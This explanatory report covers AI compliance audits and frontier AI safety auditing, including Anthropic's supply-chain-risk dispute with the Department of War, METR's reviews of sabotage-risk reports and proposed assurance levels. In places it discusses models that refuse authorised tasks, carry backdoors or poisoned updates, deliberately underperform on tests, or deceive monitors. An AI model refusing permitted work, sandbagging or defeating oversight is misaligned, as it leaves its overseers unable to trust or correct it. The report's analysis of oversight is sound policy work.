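Both defences depend on what the company did, so a certificate is evidence but isn't enough by itself. If Alder's last audit was in March and the violation happened in October, Alder would still have to show that it was following the standard in October.

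### What buyers ask for

When a company buys software that will handle sensitive data, its security staff usually send the seller a questionnaire, often with hundreds of questions. They might ask who can read the buyer's files or how quickly the seller closes the accounts of people who leave. A SOC 2 report covers many of these questions and includes an accountant's opinion. Some buyers accept the report in place of most of the questionnaire, and others won't consider a seller without one. The buyer can also require a yearly report in the contract, so that a seller that stops commissioning them is in breach.

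The buyer has to decide how much weight to give such a document. Anthropic, for instance, offers customers an outside attestation on NIST SP 800-171, a standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. The company tells customers that the attestation is not a government authorisation and that they must judge for themselves whether it is suitable.

FedRAMP matters more to sales because federal policy supports it. Jessica Salmoiraghi of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, told FedScoop that the authorisation becomes "a license to participate", though it doesn't oblige any agency to buy.

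State and local governments have more freedom. Anthropic recommends its ordinary Claude Enterprise product for government work that doesn't need FedRAMP, and California's state departments, cities and counties can order Claude through a statewide purchasing programme.

There is less evidence that buyers insist on ISO/IEC 42001. Microsoft's rules for its suppliers refer to the standard for some AI systems, and a buyer that large can create demand on its own. But OpenAI leaves the standard out of its compliance table for business customers, which suggests these customers ask about it less often than about SOC 2.

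Insurers seem to ask for ISO/IEC 42001 even less, and there is no public sign that a major insurer makes it a condition of cover. Cyber insurers typically ask applicants about particular measures, such as backups and two-factor authentication, whose absence has led to many claims. Insurers have much less experience of claims about AI, so they can't easily tell whether a certified company deserves a lower premium. Some would rather avoid the risk altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, AICPA's partner in a new AI certification, is betting that insurers will come to value audits, but it uses its own standard.

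### How Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business

By the end of 2025 Anthropic and Claude had passed several federal checks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the cloud services that host Claude were approved to offer it at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5, the Pentagon's levels for more sensitive unclassified work. A contract worth up to $200 million followed in July.

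The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, then asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no vendor would have a veto over the department.

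On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. A four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael gave these reasons:

- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.
- The model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.
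- Anthropic's terms restricted the department more than the law did.
- Anthropic wanted a say in operational decisions and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations.
- The company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press during the negotiations.

None of these is a finding that a FedRAMP control had failed. The first two concern security, but the fear is of an attack by the supplier itself. A FedRAMP assessor doesn't judge whether the developer might train the next version to refuse an order, or whether its terms of use suit a military.

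### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first of the two laws on 27 August. That law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

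The evidence before Lin undercut the memorandum's main claim. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government's lawyers then shifted to the risk that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin also noted that Anthropic's restrictions were already in place when the department granted the clearance and the authorisation, which suggested that it hadn't then seen them as a security risk. The credentials therefore helped Anthropic in court as evidence of officials' earlier views.

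The challenge under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

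The judges disagreed mainly about motive. The law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a system's design. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that this requires no hostile intent, while Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress was aiming at "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, fears that ordinary licence terms could now make a vendor a security risk. That seems a fair reading of the majority's reasoning. But an army has good reason to worry about software that may refuse to work, whatever the motive.

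On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing.

### Which routes stayed open?

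In the first days after Trump's order, Claude's authorisations did not protect its use in civilian agencies. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government, although nobody had found a fault in the authorised environment. Lin's preliminary order in March put most of this on hold.

The surviving designation is narrower. In Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive argued from the start that it could apply only to work done directly under the department's contracts. Anthropic now describes its effect in the same way, and says that other federal agencies, state and local governments and commercial customers can still use Claude. It lists these authorised routes:

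| Route | FedRAMP High | Impact Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government, in Palantir's environment | Yes | No |
| Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | Yes | Yes |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Yes | No |

The Bedrock route is still approved at Impact Level 5, which the Department of War defines. A defence contractor could therefore run Claude in an environment that meets the department's security rules but be barred from using it on the department's contracts. The contractor could still use Claude for its own accounting.

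## Can compliance audits build capacity to oversee frontier AI?

Routine audits can teach an AI developer to keep records and share confidential information safely, and stricter oversight would need both. There is much less evidence that these audits train people to judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough. Most published outside reviews of whether those measures are good enough come from the non-profit METR, and there is no public sign of one from an accounting firm or a certification body.

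### How routine audits could lead to harder ones

Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, goes through its first SOC 2 examination. Its engineers start recording who approved each change, because the accountant will ask. Some get used to answering an outsider's questions. Alder's lawyers draw up a confidentiality agreement, and its IT staff set up a locked-down computer where the accountant can read sensitive files.

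Two years later, an outsider wants to know whether Alder tested its newest model properly before releasing it. The records, the experienced staff and the locked-down computer already exist, and an audit firm already knows the company. If that firm hires people who understand AI, it can investigate this harder question.

Two groups of researchers who want stronger oversight make parts of this argument. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under strict terms, and think companies could do the same with safety auditors. Homewood and colleagues note that developers already use lists of controls for other audits, so a safety review could build on familiar methods. They also cite research in which employees expecting an audit worked better and sometimes told auditors about problems they had kept from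 senior managers.

### How they could get in the way

After three rounds of SOC 2, Alder's staff might come to think of an audit as a list of familiar questions with a folder of evidence for each, and wrongly treat a safety review the same way. Managers might spend months preparing for certificates instead of for that review, then assure the board that outsiders had already checked the company.

The history of financial auditing gives this worry some support. The modern profession dates from the nineteenth century, so it has had a long time to take on harder questions. Yet Brundage and colleagues recount that Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it before Enron collapsed. The United States then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly raised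 concerns about auditors who tick boxes and risk missing systemic problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system for assessing AI could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

Money is less of a worry. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic safety audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which a leading developer can easily afford on top of its certificates. Skilled people are scarcer, as the specialist organisations that assess frontier AI safety probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them at the start of 2026.

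The effect of an audit also depends on which staff deal with the auditors. In a list of the ways it assesses risk, Anthropic assigns certifications to its compliance team and tests of its usage rules to its Safeguards team. This division of labour weakens both arguments, because certification probably takes little time from the people who work on safety but also gives them little practice in answering auditors.

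### Following the rules or having good ones

A compliance review checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks.

A lapse at Anthropic shows the difference. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests of its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

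A compliance reviewer would have recorded the three-day delay as a failure. Under the new rule, that reviewer would have to approve a round of tests done two months later than the old rule allowed. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether six months is too long to wait when models improve so quickly, and whether the better tests make up for the wait.

In the same update, Anthropic admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers. Without them, a model can look less capable than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. A compliance reviewer could confirm that the techniques were missing, but judging how much that mattered requires experience testing models.

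### Who could do a compliance review?

Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm as possible reviewers. They include the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | Low | High | High | High | High |
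| Evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

These are the researchers' own judgements, and METR is among their employers. Still, the table clearly shows that the firms with the most compliance expertise know little about frontier AI. When the paper appeared in May 2025, the firms that knew most about frontier AI had never done a compliance review.

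AI audit firms have some relevant experience, since they already audit companies against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. But Homewood and colleagues think this experience is mostly with companies that use AI in their products, not with those that build the underlying models. The firms also rarely work for clients with very strict security needs. An auditor could therefore do many ISO/IEC 42001 audits without learning much about what a frontier developer's safety team does.

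The obvious answer is for a Big Four firm to lead the review and hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor, much as it hires specialists for other audits. But each firm might wrongly assume the other has checked something. The Big Four also may not want the work, because it would bring in little money by their standards and could embarrass them if a developer they had approved caused a disaster.

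### Turning a promise into a control

Many promises in safety frameworks are too vague for a reviewer to grade as written. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each promise into an objective and then into specific controls. For example, one objective might be to keep the safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. As controls, the company could review the threats every quarter, hold a meeting after each release and name two people to monitor the safety case. The reviewer then marks each control as implemented or not.

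Anthropic's current policy contains one of the easier promises to test. When a Risk Report goes through external review, the company is to send it to the reviewer within a week of sending it to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, another governing body. Suppose Alder makes a similar promise about its own board.

| Step | At Alder |
|---|---|
| Promise | The outside reviewer gets each risk report within a week of the board |
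| Control | The safety office sends both copies through a system that records the time and the version |
| Test | The accountant compares the times and the two files for every report that year |
| Exception | The reviewer got one report after ten days, without its appendix on cyberattacks |
| What the test leaves unjudged | Whether the evidence in the report supports its conclusion |

A company that publishes a report every three to six months, as Anthropic promises to, produces only two to four a year, so the accountant can check them all instead of a sample. The accountant doesn't need to know anything about AI to do this. Finding the missing appendix is useful because the reviewer couldn't comment on something Alder hadn't sent.

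But if both files had been complete and on time, Alder would have passed even if the report's reasoning was poor. Real companies' reports can have similar weaknesses. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued in the report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. An accountant who checked only the delivery dates would not have found this problem.

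METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in the survey as a "no". An accountant could have caught that, because recounting responses is ordinary audit work. A company could make such a recount a control for every figure in a risk report. This would improve the evidence using routine audit skills, although the accountant still couldn't judge whether a survey was the right evidence to collect.

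Other promises contain almost nothing an accountant can test. Anthropic says it "will try to work toward" having the external review finished before its board considers the report. The company could miss that target every time and still say it was trying. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews of vague commitments like this can become "mere box-ticking exercises". They advise companies to state what will trigger an action and who must take it.

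### Three levels of ambition

Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of a compliance review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, models and technical systems |
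| Method | Grade the framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

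Homewood and colleagues think the first two are feasible for a leading developer doing its first review. But the minimalist version would build very little capacity. The accounting firm wouldn't need to learn about AI, the safety team might never meet the reviewer, and the public would learn roughly as much as it does from a SOC 2 badge. Homewood and colleagues themselves say that merely announcing a review gives outsiders minimal assurance.

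The second version is more promising because accountants and evaluators would have to work together. The accountants would see how a model test works, and the evaluators would learn to document their checks well enough for someone else to repeat them. A company that plans to end up with a detailed list of controls can start with a short list and add to it. Starting by grading vague promises would give it much less to build on.

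### Frontier AI auditing and its four levels

Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditing to be broader than a compliance review. They define it as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have "deep, secure access to non-public information". They use "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

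Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, the auditor mostly takes the company's word, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
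| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the model's workings; decision records, training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
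| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware tests, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, for example those that have come within three months of the state of the art in the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by midyear. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment in tools that don't yet exist. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's companies.

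A SOC 2 examination doesn't fit on this scale, since its accountants don't test what a model can do. In some ways it is stricter than AAL-1, because the accountant for a Type 2 report tests the company's controls, while an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on the company's statements.

Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier AI auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise". If the rules are too rigid, companies will work towards the measure instead of the safety it stands for, and the rules will soon be out of date because standards take years to revise while AI changes within months. Rules that are too loose would let companies shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose fixing the goals, letting auditors change their methods, and setting up a body like the PCAOB that can inspect auditors and take away their credentials. The PCAOB's experience suggests that such a body would help but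 wouldn't end box-ticking.

### Are there really no precedents?

Brundage and colleagues describe SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits as mature and widely used, including by some leading developers. They find checks on AI-specific security, such as protecting model weights, "far less developed". They also warn that a developer can protect its public service well while leaving its training systems exposed. A SOC 2 system boundary can hide this gap.

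In an appendix on current practice, they compare only assessments of technical systems and write that they "are not aware of established precedents" for assessments of AI companies' risk culture or internal processes. This brief remark explains the scope of the comparison and is not a considered verdict on the ISO standard, but it bears directly on whether routine audits can lead to harder ones.

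The claim is too strong if it refers to internal processes in general, because ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine those, and Anthropic had held its certificate for a year when the paper came out. If the researchers meant the processes by which a company decides whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable, the certificate is at best a partial precedent. It shows that outsiders can interview a frontier developer's staff and read its records, but not that they can tell a good decision from a bad one.

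The remark is more accurate about risk culture. SOC 2 has criteria on ethics and board oversight, but an accountant can accept a signed code of conduct and meeting minutes as sufficient evidence. Neither shows whether a researcher with a worrying test result would dare to delay a launch.

### What outsiders have reviewed so far

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had both promised outside compliance reviews. Under Anthropic's current policy, the yearly review is to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". There is no public sign that either company has completed a review, and Anthropic's log of policy changes, which ran to 26 May 2026, doesn't mention one. Anthropic may have had a private review, since its policy doesn't commit it to publishing the result.

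Adequacy reviews have progressed much further. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw both the full text and the public version, and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers who see only the public version can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention that OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, which anyone can download.

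METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) followed in March and covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. For both the sabotage report and the one on automated research, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, so readers can see what Anthropic changed.

In all of these, the reviewers responded to a case that the company had written. METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, making its own assessment of the risks from AI that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR says it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects, and that the process had "no established template".

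| Subject | Reviewer | Kind of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | METR | Adequacy | Redactions justified on balance |
| OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss | Several outsiders | Adequacy | Criticisms and recommendations |
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR | Adequacy | Evidence generally clear, more analysis needed in places |
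| Anthropic's case on automated research, May 2026 | METR | Adequacy | Conclusion probably right, evidence inadequate |
| Internal use of AI at four developers, early 2026 | METR | METR's own risk assessment | Published report |
| Anthropic's and G42's compliance with their frameworks | Not public | Compliance | Promised, no published result found |

These reviews are mostly voluntary. Under its policy, Anthropic must get one only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar", but Anthropic may soon reach it. The bar is the same as the automated research threshold, which the company said in its November filing it had met, based on what it expects from future models.

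The order of events doesn't fit well with the hope that routine audits lead naturally to harder ones. A small group of evaluators went straight to adequacy reviews, but if that hope were right, compliance reviews by accountants should have come first. Routine audits may still have helped in a less obvious way, because METR got a SOC 2 report on its own systems, which could reassure developers that it will protect their secrets.

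### An accountant's team and a safety auditor's team

The differences are easiest to see next to AAL-2, the level that Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach.

| | SOC 2 team | AAL-2 team |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Accounting, IT controls, sampling | AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists in fields such as biology |
| Access | Records, settings and staff relevant to the service in scope | Records and staff across the company, training logs, and models with their safeguards removed |
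| Tests | Checks of the controls the company lists | The auditors' own tests, with freedom to widen the scope |
| Independence | Professional licences and peer review | Limits on dependence on one client, waiting periods for staff who change sides, published terms |
| Who pays | The company | Possibly still the company |
| What the public sees | Usually a badge | A summary of the findings |

The widest gap between compliance auditing and overseeing frontier AI is in skills. An accounting firm can hire biologists and machine-learning researchers, but it must compete with the developers for them. A year of checking whether former employees still have accounts won't teach its existing staff to recognise when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

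Compliance auditors already have some of the access that safety auditors would need. SOC 2 teams interview staff and read confidential records, and the secure rooms and agreements they use would also suit a safety auditor. Access to a model without its safeguards carries more risk, since a leak could help someone build a weapon.

AI evaluators could learn from accountants about independence. An evaluator that publishes a harsh review risks losing access to the developer's next model, and it has few other companies to turn to. Losing one AI client would have little effect on a Big Four firm. Anthropic's policy partly addresses evaluators' dependence by ruling out reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, or who have a financial interest in Anthropic. But no licensing board oversees evaluators as one does accountants. The AI Evaluator Forum,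 which METR, RAND and six other organisations founded in December 2025, has begun to write common standards on matters such as disclosing who did a review and what they could see.

### Six companies need auditors by the end of December

Demand for safety auditors is about to rise sharply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so they may have to choose auditors before the standards are ready.

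Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic and AWS, and the article discloses that the firm sells the kind of accredited assurance it discusses. The question is still fair, because an accredited certifier has someone checking its work and a new AI auditor may not.

The industry may eventually get a common body to test advanced models before release, but not in time to help the six companies in December. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks about such a body between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one in July, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

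If each of the six companies wanted a team of ten specialists, they would need 60 people. METR and Apollo Research together employed between 36 and 70 people at the start of 2026, and those people already have work to do. The companies will therefore probably have to use accountants or certifiers for part of the job. Those firms could start checking records, access controls and promises with set dates immediately. They would need evaluators' help with the rest, and a company in a hurry could easily settle for only the checks that accountants and certifiers can already do.
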